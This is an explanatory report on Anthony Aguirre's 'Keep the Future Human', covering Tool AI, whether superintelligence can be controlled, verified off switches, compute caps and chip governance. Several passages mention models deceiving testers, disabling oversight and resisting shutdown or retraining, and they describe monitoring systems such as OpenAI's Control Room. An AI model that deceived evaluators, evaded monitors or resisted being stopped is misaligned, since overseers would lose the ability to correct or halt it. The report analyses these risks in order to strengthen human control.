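# Controllable General-Purpose AI in Anthony Aguirre's "Keep the Future Human"

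## What does Aguirre propose to build instead of AGI?

In March 2025, the physicist Anthony Aguirre published *Keep the Future Human*, a long essay on AI policy. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do more or less all the intellectual work that people do. Several of the largest technology companies are trying to build one. Aguirre thinks governments should prevent this, at least for now, and that developers should instead build what he calls Tool AI, systems that remain controllable tools for human use. Tool AI includes narrow systems, such as a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and broad ones that can write, reason and program across many fields while people keep control of them. Aguirre doesn't give the broad kind its own name, so this report calls it "controllable general-purpose AI."

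Aguirre holds a chair in the physics of information at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and much of his research has been in cosmology. His biography on the Keep the Future Human website also lists him as co-founder and executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. In 2023 the institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Aguirre describes the views in his essay as compatible with the institute's position but asks readers not to take them as official.

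### How the essay changed

The argument first went online in November 2023, before it had its present title. By February 2024, in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2024) was asking for a halt to "superhuman general-purpose AI", meaning AI that beats people at cognitive tasks in general, as programs already do at chess and Go. At that point he drew the boundary at a set amount of computation. Systems that needed less than this to train and run were "inside the Gate", and developers could continue with them. He preferred this measure because computation tracks capability fairly well and an auditor can count it, whereas he expected limits based on capability or risk to be hard to define.

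That scheme did not single out independent action. The 2024 text lists agency, the ability to plan and act in pursuit of goals, in a table of fourteen human capabilities that AI systems had weakly or hardly at all. Aguirre did not expect the weakness to last. He gave a 5% chance that agency would reach a high human level through bigger models alone, a 90% chance that developers would reach that level by combining current methods with other known ones, and a 5% chance that they would need something new.

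A further revision, from mid-2024 or later, mentions "loyal" and "sovereign" AI but still bases its policy on computation. The March 2025 version introduces both the three-property definition of AGI and the term Tool AI. Before that, the permitted systems had little in common except their size. Aguirre already recommended that developers assemble them from parts people could inspect, but this was advice about how to use the allowed computation. In the 2025 version, he keeps the computation limits as a backstop but would also permit a system because it is narrow, weak, or unable to do much unless a person directs it. A very capable general-purpose system can therefore qualify as a tool, which the older scheme had no way to express.

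### Three properties and four grades

Aguirre takes the letters of AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is independence of action. Generality is breadth of scope, including the ability to take on tasks the system wasn't trained for. Intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but has little generality or intelligence. A small language model is general but not very capable or independent. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players but can only play Go. Aguirre thinks the risks are most acute when a system is high in all three properties, which he calls the triple intersection.

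He also sorts general-purpose AI into grades. A human-competitive system performs tasks at about the level of an average person, and sometimes better. An expert-competitive system matches human experts at most tasks and has significant but limited autonomy. Full AGI autonomously does roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above the level of top experts. Superintelligence far exceeds the combined ability of human experts; the example in the 2024 text is a system more capable at theoretical physics than all theoretical physicists and their institutions together.

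The grades matter because Aguirre thinks human-competitive and even expert-competitive AI might be manageable when it acts autonomously, since the world already more or less copes with many clever people who have wills of their own. But he objects to full AGI and what he thinks would follow it.

### The case against AGI

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. Competition forces people to delegate more and more control to AI systems as those systems improve.
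2. AGI leads on to superintelligence.
3. No human can control something much faster and more complex than any human.
4. So AGI would absorb the power of the people who build it, where a tool would add to their power.

Aguirre begins his discussion of delegation with small cases. Students use AI for assignments because other students do, and artists and programmers use it because otherwise someone who does will undercut them. He then imagines a chief executive whose competitors have AGI "aides" that make faster and better decisions, so she gets one too. She can see that it delivers what she asked for, but she understands very little of how, and soon it is advising her on what to ask for. The advice is consistently good, and eventually her job consists of clicking "yes, go ahead", though nobody has seized control from her. The story depends only on rivalry and reliable software, which makes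 it the easiest of the premises to accept. However, it describes competition without rules. The law forbids airlines from flying passengers without pilots, even though they compete hard, and Aguirre's own programme relies on similar laws being possible for AI.

Between states the same pressure becomes a matter of war. Aguirre counts four ways in which a race to AGI could end:

- The racers stop, by agreement or because someone makes them.
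- One of them wins and stops the others.
- They destroy one another's capacity to race.
- Several reach superintelligence at about the same time.

Winning a race to AGI would be hard because the winner would have to keep everyone else from catching up. A nuclear-armed rival that saw this coming would have strong reasons to sabotage or attack the project. The danger would remain even if the AGI obeyed its owner perfectly, because the rival would fear what the owner could do with it.

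Aguirre expects AGI to lead to superintelligence partly because of the same competition among developers and among their customers, and partly because of how AGI is defined. If full AGI can do roughly all intellectual work at expert level, including AI research, it can design its own successor. He sees nothing special about the human level that would stop the process there. He adds that the progression is not inevitable, because a small number of developers who felt no pressure to race could hold it back. His forecast therefore depends on the premise about competition. It also assumes that better researchers are enough to keep progress going when experiments and chips remain scarce.

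### Can anyone control something so much faster?

Aguirre's argument about control uses the example of a chief executive who cannot follow everything that happens in her company. With the right staff, she still understands the big picture and makes the decisions. Aguirre then supposes that everyone else in the company starts to work at a hundred times her speed. He argues that a superintelligence would be worse, because it would also think in ways she could not comprehend.

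Aguirre formalizes this point with the law of requisite variety, which the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby set out in the 1950s. Suppose a regulator faces D possible disturbances and has R possible responses, and that for any given response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then the regulator cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R. With 100 disturbances and 10 responses, at least 10 outcomes remain. Aguirre's rough version is that a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the controlled system has degrees of freedom. A person in charge of a superintelligence would have far too few. He compares this to a fern controlling General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to "do what the fern wants", the two differ so much in speed and range of action that "control" would not apply. He writes that the impossibility "approaches a mathematical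 fact", and a note explains that he chose "approaches" because the formal results are less thorough and less well vetted than those of pure mathematics.

Aguirre defends this premise at greater length in a later essay, *Control Inversion*. He argues that meaningful control requires people to be able to comprehend the system, modify its goals, set bounds on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He distinguishes control from alignment, a looser term for making a system's aims agree with what people want. He argues that even perfect alignment would not bring control, because the gap in speed and complexity would remain. He illustrates this gap again with the executive, who now experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of her growing company. Without alignment, control would be harder still, because people would have to enforce every restriction against a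 faster and better strategist. He adds that commercial and national races would wear down whatever safeguards engineers designed, and that the passage from AGI to superintelligence would be much quicker than people commonly assume. He recommends no policy in the essay, but he concedes that developers might in theory reach a controlled superintelligence through formally verified systems, which have mathematically proven properties, if they worked with extreme care and expanded capability gradually. Aguirre thinks this would take a near-complete reversal of current practice.

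The conditions of Ashby's law raise a serious objection to the premise. The limit of D/R holds only if different disturbances lead to different outcomes under the same response. An off switch breaks that condition, because pressing it has the same outcome, a stopped machine, whatever the machine was doing. People also don't usually need to determine every detail of what they control. Shareholders know very little about what goes on inside General Motors, but they can still replace its board. Aguirre's first executive is in the same position before her company speeds up, and he grants that she is in charge. A person might likewise be able to keep a superintelligence within a few important limits, even if they couldn't steer it from moment to moment.

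An off switch works only if the AI system doesn't interfere with it. Aguirre expects a capable system to interfere, because power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. He points to evaluations in which existing models deceived their testers, tried to disable oversight or acted to avoid shutdown and retraining. He also doubts that people could use weaker AI to control stronger AI, as some companies plan to. He compares this to a fern trying to control General Motors by charming a first-grader, who writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the chief executive. The company then serves the fern's interests about as much as the people running it happen to care about ferns.

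That answer is persuasive, but it means the premise now rests on a gap in engineering. Nobody knows how to give a very capable system dependable goals or limits it cannot break, but no theorem shows that this is impossible. This weaker claim fits better with the rest of Aguirre's programme, which includes research into proofs of properties such as a human always being able to shut a given program down. It is also enough for his immediate purpose, since not knowing how to control a machine is a good reason not to build it yet.

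### Tool AI and the option of AGI later

Aguirre proposes Tool AI, which he describes in his table of grades as combining human-competitive general-purpose AI, narrow AI and guaranteed control. In the main text he lists systems that answer questions without acting on the answers, narrow systems, and general systems at human but not superhuman level. He does not promise that these would be safe. A chainsaw is a tool that can cut off a leg, but it is a different kind of hazard from a pet tiger. He uses the term "Gate closure" for the rules that would prevent full AGI and superintelligence, which combine computation limits, liability and safety regulation.

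The idea of building tools instead of agents predates Aguirre. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, for assuming that advanced AI would have to be an agent. In his terms, an agent works out which action best serves a goal and carries it out. A tool works out the same thing but shows the result to a person, as Google Maps shows a route to a driver. Eric Drexler developed a related picture, Comprehensive AI Services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described AI as many services that each do a bounded task, including developing new services, and that together can be as capable as a single general agent. Aguirre cites Drexler in both the 2024 and the 2025 texts, and adopts the idea of composite systems that are both very general and very capable only as a whole. He also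 wants to force developers to build this way. He accepts that modular designs may take more effort than one enormous network trained by brute force, and in the 2024 text he allows that they may also be less powerful, so he proposes limits on computation that would rule out the enormous network.

Aguirre leaves open the possibility of building AGI later. His wording in 2024 was "Not now, perhaps not ever", and in 2025 he allows for people to build "some form of genuinely controllable AGI" if that proves possible. He even allows for them to decide that machines should run the world, provided they have a deep scientific understanding of AI and first hold a discussion that includes most of humanity. He favors waiting because, if AGI has benefits that tools cannot supply, people can still get them once someone can guarantee that it is safe, whereas a society that has lost control of a superintelligence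 cannot try again. "Almost everyone", he writes, would still reap the rewards. The exceptions would include people who die in the meantime of diseases that a faster route might have cured, and Aguirre counts slower medical progress as a real drawback of his proposal.

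## Which general-purpose systems count as controllable?

Aguirre puts his working definitions in two appendices, one on liability and one on safety standards. Together they leave a general-purpose system three ways to count as controllable:

- It is capable but passive.
- It acts autonomously but is weak.
- It is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, and its developer can guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable.

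Narrow systems also qualify, however good they are at their job, but they aren't general-purpose.

In Appendix C, Aguirre defines a passive system as one with very little ability to take actions or carry out complex multistep tasks without direct human involvement and control, "even under modest modification". His example in the main text is a question-answering "oracle". A weak system is roughly one that falls below human expert level at its intended tasks, such as a capable and trustworthy but limited personal assistant. A system has a sufficient guarantee if it is provably safe, or if a risk analysis finds that its expected harm is negligible. An oracle can count as passive at any level of intelligence, so only the separate limits on computation restrict how intelligent it may be.

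### Tests and cases

In Appendix D, Aguirre turns the three properties into tests:

- Autonomy is strong if the system performs many-step tasks or takes complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight. It is also strong if the system "can easily be made to" do so.
- Generality is strong if the system has a wide scope, performs tasks that nobody deliberately trained it for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones.
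- Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to do this across a broad range of tasks.

The phrase "can easily be made to" closes a loophole. Without it, a developer could disconnect the tools from a model that plans well and call the model passive, even though any customer could reconnect them. The customer would only need a wrapper, a simple program that passes the model's output to a web browser or command line, returns the result and prompts the model for the next step.

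Aguirre acknowledges that wrappers can turn language models into agents, yet he lists GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, as a system without strong autonomy. These positions are consistent only if autonomy depends partly on how reliably a system completes tasks. If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability p, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. For a task of 20 steps, 90% reliability per step gives a 12% chance of success, 97% gives 54%, and 99.5% gives 90%. A wrapper that makes a poor agent out of one model can therefore make a good agent out of a more reliable one. A developer who improves a model's accuracy may make it autonomous in Aguirre's sense without intending to.

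Aguirre doesn't classify every system on every property. Entries marked with an asterisk in the table below are inferred from his definitions.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes | Weak* | Weak | Strong | A tool, because it is narrow and passive |
| Self-driving car | Strong | Weak | Depends on how well it drives* | A tool, because it is narrow |
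| GPT-4 | Weak | Strong | Weak | Controllable general-purpose AI, both passive and weak |
| o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length | Depends on its reliability in a wrapper* | Strong* | Strong | Controllable if passive; otherwise it needs a guarantee |
| Personal agent that browses, sends email and makes purchases | Strong* | Strong* | Depends on the underlying model* | Controllable if weak; otherwise it needs a guarantee |

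Aguirre classifies GPT-4 as strong in generality but not in intelligence or autonomy, so it isn't an example of a system that is expert and general yet passive. o3 would be a better test because Aguirre counts it as strongly intelligent, though he doesn't classify its autonomy. Elsewhere in the essay he suggests that o3, with tools and supporting software, might already match experts in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences.

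The only system Aguirre lists as strong in both generality and intelligence is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and many Atari games without knowing their rules in advance. DeepMind trained it separately for each game, so it does not seem to pass a test that requires handling tasks it wasn't trained for. Appendix D has no clear example of an expert, general and passive system, although this kind of tool would be the most useful.

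The two appendices also measure weakness differently. Appendix C uses the tasks a system is intended for, and Appendix D uses the tasks it does best. Suppose a company sells an office assistant that is mediocre at arranging meetings but writes software as well as a senior engineer. The assistant is weak by Appendix C's measure but might not be by Appendix D's. Appendix D's test is better, because users will find out what else a product can do even if its developer describes its purpose modestly. Neither measure accounts for how fast a system runs or how many copies are running. A thousand agents just below expert level could do things that one could not, and Aguirre lists fast operation and easy copying among AI's advantages over people.

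### Meaningful human control

The third way to qualify depends on what Aguirre calls "meaningful human control". In *Engineering the future*, his chapter on Tool AI, he divides this into two requirements. People should be deeply and centrally involved in what the system does and should not delegate the key decisions to it. To the extent that the system acts autonomously, guarantees must limit what it can do.

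Having a person approve each action does not satisfy the first requirement. In Aguirre's story about delegation, the chief executive ends up clicking "yes, go ahead" on everything without making any of the decisions. Asking for approval less often may work better, since people pay more attention to a few serious questions than to hundreds of trivial ones. OpenAI does something like this with its coding agent, Codex. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that OpenAI generally requires staff who use Codex to run Auto-Review, which picks out actions that look risky and hands them back to the user. Software therefore chooses which actions the user decides on.

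For the second requirement, Aguirre wants a number for the probability of something happening and "a reason to believe that number". Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures, for example the mean time between failures of a component. Justifying the number is usually harder than producing it. If n independent and representative trials pass without an accident, a developer can be 95% confident that the true accident rate is below about 3/n, so showing that an agent causes a serious accident in fewer than one in a million tasks would take about three million clean trials. The agent must also behave the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Aguirre cites models that deceived their testers, and even a long clean record would prove little about a system like that.

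### What mathematical proof can guarantee

This is one reason to want formal verification as well as tests. A test tries a program on particular inputs, whereas a mathematical proof covers every input that its assumptions allow. Aguirre writes that engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs. He expects AI to help them verify much more complex programs, including wrappers and eventually AI systems themselves. Those AI systems would probably have architectures quite different from today's. He credits the idea to Steve Omohundro, Max Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio, David Dalrymple and others, and he wants the US government to fund a large programme to develop it.

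A wrapper with an off switch shows how this could work. Suppose the wrapper is the only route by which a model can reach the outside world, and engineers want to prove that it forwards nothing after a person presses "stop":

1. They write the wrapper so that it checks a stop flag immediately before it forwards each request.
2. They prove that pressing "stop" sets the flag and that no instruction the model can send will clear it.
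3. They prove that every path through the code that forwards a request first passes the check, and that nothing can come between the check and the forwarding.

The wrapper therefore forwards nothing once the flag is set, whatever the model produces. The engineers don't have to understand the billions of numbers inside the model to know this.

Elsewhere in the essay, Aguirre mentions theorems showing that no method can predict what every possible program will do without running it. This kind of proof is still possible because engineers can write a particular program so that they can prove things about it. Developers don't write neural networks line by line in this way, which is why Aguirre expects that verified AI would need a different design.

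Proofs about what an AI system does to the world are much harder. Researchers often call this field guaranteed safe AI. They want to combine a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system's actions lead only to those outcomes. The standard objection is that such a proof applies to the model, which may differ from the world.

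The objection is easy to put in terms of Aguirre's own standard. Let F be a failure and M the event that the model is accurate in every way that matters. Then:

P(F) ≤ P(F given M) + P(not M)

A valid proof makes the first term zero, leaving only the chance that the model is wrong, which better proof software can't reduce. AI has become much better at mathematics since Aguirre wrote his essay, so finding a proof is now less of an obstacle than writing down the right model and the right definition of harm.

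How much this matters depends on what the engineers are trying to prove. To prove that an off switch works, they need a model of some computers and the connections between them. They can still make mistakes, such as forgetting a connection, but they understand this hardware well and can inspect it. To prove that an AI system will never help anyone make a biological weapon, they would need a model of biology and human behaviour. Supporters can reply that the model doesn't have to be exact, because it can allow for a wide range of possibilities and a monitor can stop the system when events fall outside that range. That helps when things go wrong slowly and visibly, but someone planning an attack wouldn't act that way. Formal verification therefore looks much more promising for proving that people can stop a system than for proving that everything it does is harmless. Aguirre's own example is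 a proof of the first kind, that a human can shut a program down.

### How close do current safeguards come?

OpenAI described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It restricts what each model can access, runs the work in virtual machines, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to break through these barriers. The strictest containment ends once employees start to use a model for real work. The model can then reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, and OpenAI has to rely more on the model's alignment, on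 programs that block dangerous requests, and on monitoring.

OpenAI also has something close to the off switch in Aguirre's example. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the process in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job tries to run the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it does not. Stopping the output can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software blocks all such requests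 by default. The system covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on frontier models, while released products have separate shutdown procedures.

This is good engineering, and the explanation of the 35-second delay is the sort of reason Aguirre asks for. But a guarantee in his sense would also need the probability that the switch fails when someone uses it and the probability that nobody uses it soon enough. The second is probably larger. In a September 2026 incident, before OpenAI announced Control Room, its monitors detected a problem within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that stopping the job took two and a half hours. Even 35 seconds could be a long time for a very fast system. At a hundred times human speed, which Aguirre uses as a minimum when he describes superintelligence, a system could do almost an hour of human work in that time.

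A safety case would bring such evidence together in one argument about risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It says that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, the kinds of industry Aguirre takes as his model, is difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity. If OpenAI is right, no developer can yet give the guarantee Aguirre asks for when a frontier system is strong in all three properties. For now, the most capable general systems would have to qualify by being passive.

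### Systems made of smaller parts

Aguirre adopts from Drexler the idea of composite systems, which would combine AI models with ordinary software in ways that people can monitor and understand. Some parts may be black boxes, but none should be close to AGI. In drug research, for example, a language model could search the literature and suggest targets, a narrow model could predict which molecules bind to them, and ordinary software could record each result, while a chemist chose what to make. AI components might work faster if they exchanged data in a form that people can't read, but Aguirre wants human understanding to take priority.

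Building a system this way is not enough to make it controllable. A composite system is strong in generality and intelligence by design, even when its parts are weak, so it still has to be passive as a whole or have a guarantee. Aguirre gives the example of a system in which one copy of a model generates several solutions to a mathematical problem, a second checks them, and a third combines the results. He says such arrangements can make AI dramatically more capable.

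OpenAI has gone much further in this direction. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI cites this as one reason research needs tighter controls than released products. If each agent wrote a thousand words of plain English an hour, together they would write ten million, and it would take more than 600 people reading at normal speed to keep up. In practice, other AI systems would have to do the monitoring. Agents that build on one another's results can also pass on mistakes or dishonest shortcuts that a person might not notice when inspecting any one agent.

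The drug-research system has fewer parts, each with a fixed job, and work stops until the chemist chooses. These features keep it under control, but developers could drop all of them and still call their system modular. A rule favouring composite systems would therefore have to specify where people make the decisions and how much material each person has to check.

### Purpose-built tools

Aguirre's 2026 essay series *A Better Path for AI* puts more weight on what a tool is for. In *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, an episode of his institute's podcast, he argues for "purpose-built" tools under meaningful human control, along with liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation. In 2025 he had encouraged companies to keep building general oracles and general systems at human level, so "purpose-built" could mean that his proposal is now narrower.

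It could mean that each tool should be narrow in the sense of Appendix C, with a small, fixed set of tasks that its developers designed and trained it for. A general chatbot would then no longer qualify. But it could also allow products built for one purpose on top of a general model, such as a legal research service that runs on a language model and declines other work. Aguirre keeps meaningful human control as a condition, and both general and narrow systems can meet it. On this broader reading, general-purpose systems still qualify, but a company would have to say what each product is for and build its controls around that use. The makers of today's general chatbots don't have to do either.

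## How would the limits be enforced?

Aguirre separates the AI that governments should prohibit, mainly runaway progress to superintelligence, from the powerful general systems they should manage. He bases the prohibition on computation because a prohibition needs a precise definition, and he relies on courts and regulators for less clear cases. He therefore proposes four measures: developers would report their computation, governments would cap it, courts would hold the makers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable, and regulators would license systems according to risk.

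### Counting the computation

Aguirre measures computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. He would have developers report every model that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or runs faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, a speed that requires about a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips. At first, developers would submit good-faith estimates every quarter. Eventually, each output would carry a cryptographically signed record of the computation behind it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps public databases on AI, had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP.

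Deciding which computation to count is the hard part. Published figures usually cover only a model's final training run, but Aguirre's Appendix A counts every digital computation whose result could have changed the output. This includes preparing the data, running any other AI model that supplied some of it, and training that other model. The count stops where a person has significantly changed the input, and it excludes failed attempts that a person looked at and discarded.

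Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, uses another 10²⁵ FLOP to have it write practice problems, and then trains a small model on those problems with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The usual count for the small model would be 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Appendix A, the total is 5.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP because it also includes the compute used to train the large model and write the problems. This rule prevents a company from passing on a very large model's abilities through a small one that looks harmless because its own training used little compute.

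The web is full of text written by AI, so if the rule were applied strictly, the total for a new model trained on web text would include the training computation of every model whose unedited output was in its data. A workable standard would have to ignore small traces and say how much editing counts as "significant". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that industry has common accounting standards for money and energy but none for computation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has published some guidelines, which Aguirre considers less precise and less complete than his own.

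Existing laws use computation mostly to decide whom they cover. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it doesn't require developers to report how much computation went into each model and output.

### How tight are the caps?

The second measure is a pair of hard limits, 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running a system. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so about 100,000 of them would reach the speed limit. A cluster running at that speed would reach the training limit in about 116 days.

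How restrictive the cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s is depends on the system. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to produce text as fast as a person thinks, so the cap is 10,000 to 100,000 times that. But o3's long reasoning takes far more computation, which he estimates at 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP for each question in ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that competent people solve in 10 to 100 seconds. To match their speed, o3 would need about 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the same as the cap.

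The cap is becoming less strict than the second comparison suggests. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. If the computation needed has fallen at even the slowest of those rates since March 2025, the cap would now let a system match o3's performance while running at nearly fifty times human speed.

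The cap treats a connected network as a single system, so the computation of agents that work together is added up. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem would reach the cap if each used 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the top of Aguirre's estimate for generating text at human speed. The cap therefore allows an AI workforce as large as a big research institution's.

The cap should also leave room for ordinary business. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers each used the equivalent of 615,000 to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, or six to seventeen times the cap. Most of their customers' conversations don't affect one another, so these conversations are separate series of outputs under Appendix A's definition. However, the appendix also suggests using the whole cluster's speed as an approximation, which would put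 a popular chatbot over the cap, so regulators would have to use the definition instead.

The essay is less clear about how the 10²⁷ limit applies to long-running work. Its appendices apply the limit to training, while its main text applies it to all the computation behind an output. On the second reading, an agent working on one problem at full speed would reach the limit within 116 days, however little training it had. The second reading deals better with developers' shift from longer training to longer reasoning.

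### Have models already passed the training cap?

In March 2025, no existing model had taken 10²⁷ FLOP to train. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list is still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But Epoch AI also finds that training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year, doubling about every five months. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a *New York Times* figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of nearly an octillion calculations, just under 10²⁷. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a model it identifies as "probably" Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

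Epoch AI's data don't show any model above the cap, and the only estimate that puts one there is a guess about a company's unpublished figures. But all these numbers use the customary count. Aguirre's Appendix A would also count data preparation and any earlier models that supplied training data, and GPT-6 Astra would need only about a tenth more to exceed the cap. By Aguirre's accounting, some 2026 models have probably passed it. He intended the cap to stop models before anyone built them, because a system is very hard to withdraw once people use it.

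Better algorithms weaken the cap too. Aguirre cites a finding from image recognition that the computation needed for a given performance falls by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that holds for general systems, a fixed cap would allow about five times as much effective computation by December 2026 and ten times as much by autumn 2027. To keep the same ceiling on capability, governments would by then have to lower the cap to 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of what Grok 4 used.

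The speed limit has a similar problem. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

Aguirre concedes most of this. He says that a fixed limit might not be useful for long, would let an international agency lower it, and expects that rules about risk or capability may have to replace it. He argues that the limits would provide valuable time in the meantime. That is a fair defence, but each reduction would outlaw models that companies had built legally, and reductions would get harder to pass as more people came to depend on those models.

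### Could chips enforce the caps?

Aguirre would use the chips themselves to catch or prevent a secret training run. ASML is the only company that makes the machines needed to etch advanced AI chips, TSMC manufactures most of the chips, and Nvidia and a few others design them. These firms could add controls like the ones that let Apple lock a stolen phone. Each chip would sign messages with a secret key and answer to a "governor", which could be the seller or a public body. The governor would have several tools:

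- It could check a chip's location by timing the reply to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away.
- It could give each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to. Training a large model takes very fast links between many chips, so this limits the size of a cluster.
- It could license a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip stops until it gets new permission. Several governments could share this power by requiring, say, three signatures out of five.

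Metering also lets the governor stop a model by withholding the next permission. OpenAI's Control Room uses a similar principle within one company.

Appendix B proposes introducing these measures in stages. The US government first asks companies within its reach to stop training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, and warns that it may lift the pause if other countries don't follow. Within about a year, developers register all runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and fast-linked clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s must regularly get permission from a governor. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips then negotiate a treaty and create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the last stage, chips report directly to that agency. Countries that refuse to join face export controls on high-end hardware.

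Aguirre argues that such controls can resist tampering, citing similar ones that have generally proved secure in phones and laptops. But a government that wanted to cheat on a treaty could take thousands of chips apart in a laboratory, which a phone thief can't. Aguirre also accepts that robust controls would need new generations of chips, though these could soon supply most of the world's computing power. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the chips in use on any given date will supply only about a sixth of the world's capacity two years later, although that would still be more than enough for a secret project.

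Chip smuggling is already a problem. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At the essay's price of about $50,000 per Nvidia B200, that would buy 60,000 chips, which together could run at roughly 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. One smuggling route could have supplied a cluster above the cap. This is a good argument for location checks, because a treaty without them could miss smuggling on this scale.

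Aguirre expects objections about surveillance. He answers that the rules would affect few companies, that the governor could receive usage figures without seeing data or models, and that anyone could inspect the reporting software. He admits that government control over computation would look a lot like nationalization, but he prefers it to governments merging with the AI companies.

His privacy promise is easier to keep for the speed limit than for the training limit. A meter shows how many operations a chip performed, but not which model they contributed to, and the count in Appendix A depends on knowing the model. An inspector could check a developer's records by rerunning part of the work. In the discussion under *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, one reader objects that rerunning the work could mean giving model weights to an adversary. The reply is that researchers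 are working on ways to keep part of a model private, though the field is young.

### Stricter plans

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, wants stricter limits than Aguirre does. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The cap is a thousandth of Aguirre's and about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, so nobody could legally train another GPT-4 in the same way. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe.

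The lower cap would stay effective for longer. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, making up a factor of a thousand takes about seven and a half years. MIRI would also restrict dangerous research, which would slow the improvement. Aguirre proposes no general ban of this kind, so his cap would lose its effect sooner. But research is much harder to monitor than a data centre, and the draft treaty acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

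Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, a plan that would put all frontier AI development under a single international body and replace his graduated rules with categorical prohibitions. A single developer would have nobody to race against and would be easier to inspect than several. It would also hold enormous power, a danger he takes seriously elsewhere in the essay. His own objection is that the plan needs even more political will than his does.

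No American law caps computation. The nearest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress. According to Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*, the act would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

### Who pays for the harm?

Aguirre wants legislators to change liability law straight away, because developers are already liable for damage and courts don't need detailed technical standards to begin. A system strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence would count as "abnormally dangerous", as explosives do under existing law. Its developer would be strictly liable, so it would have to pay for harm even if it had taken every reasonable care. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the whole sum from any company responsible. If an agent emptied someone's bank account, the victim could sue the company that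 made the model, and that company could then seek a share from the one that built the agent. Judges could also order developers to stop dangerous work before any harm occurred.

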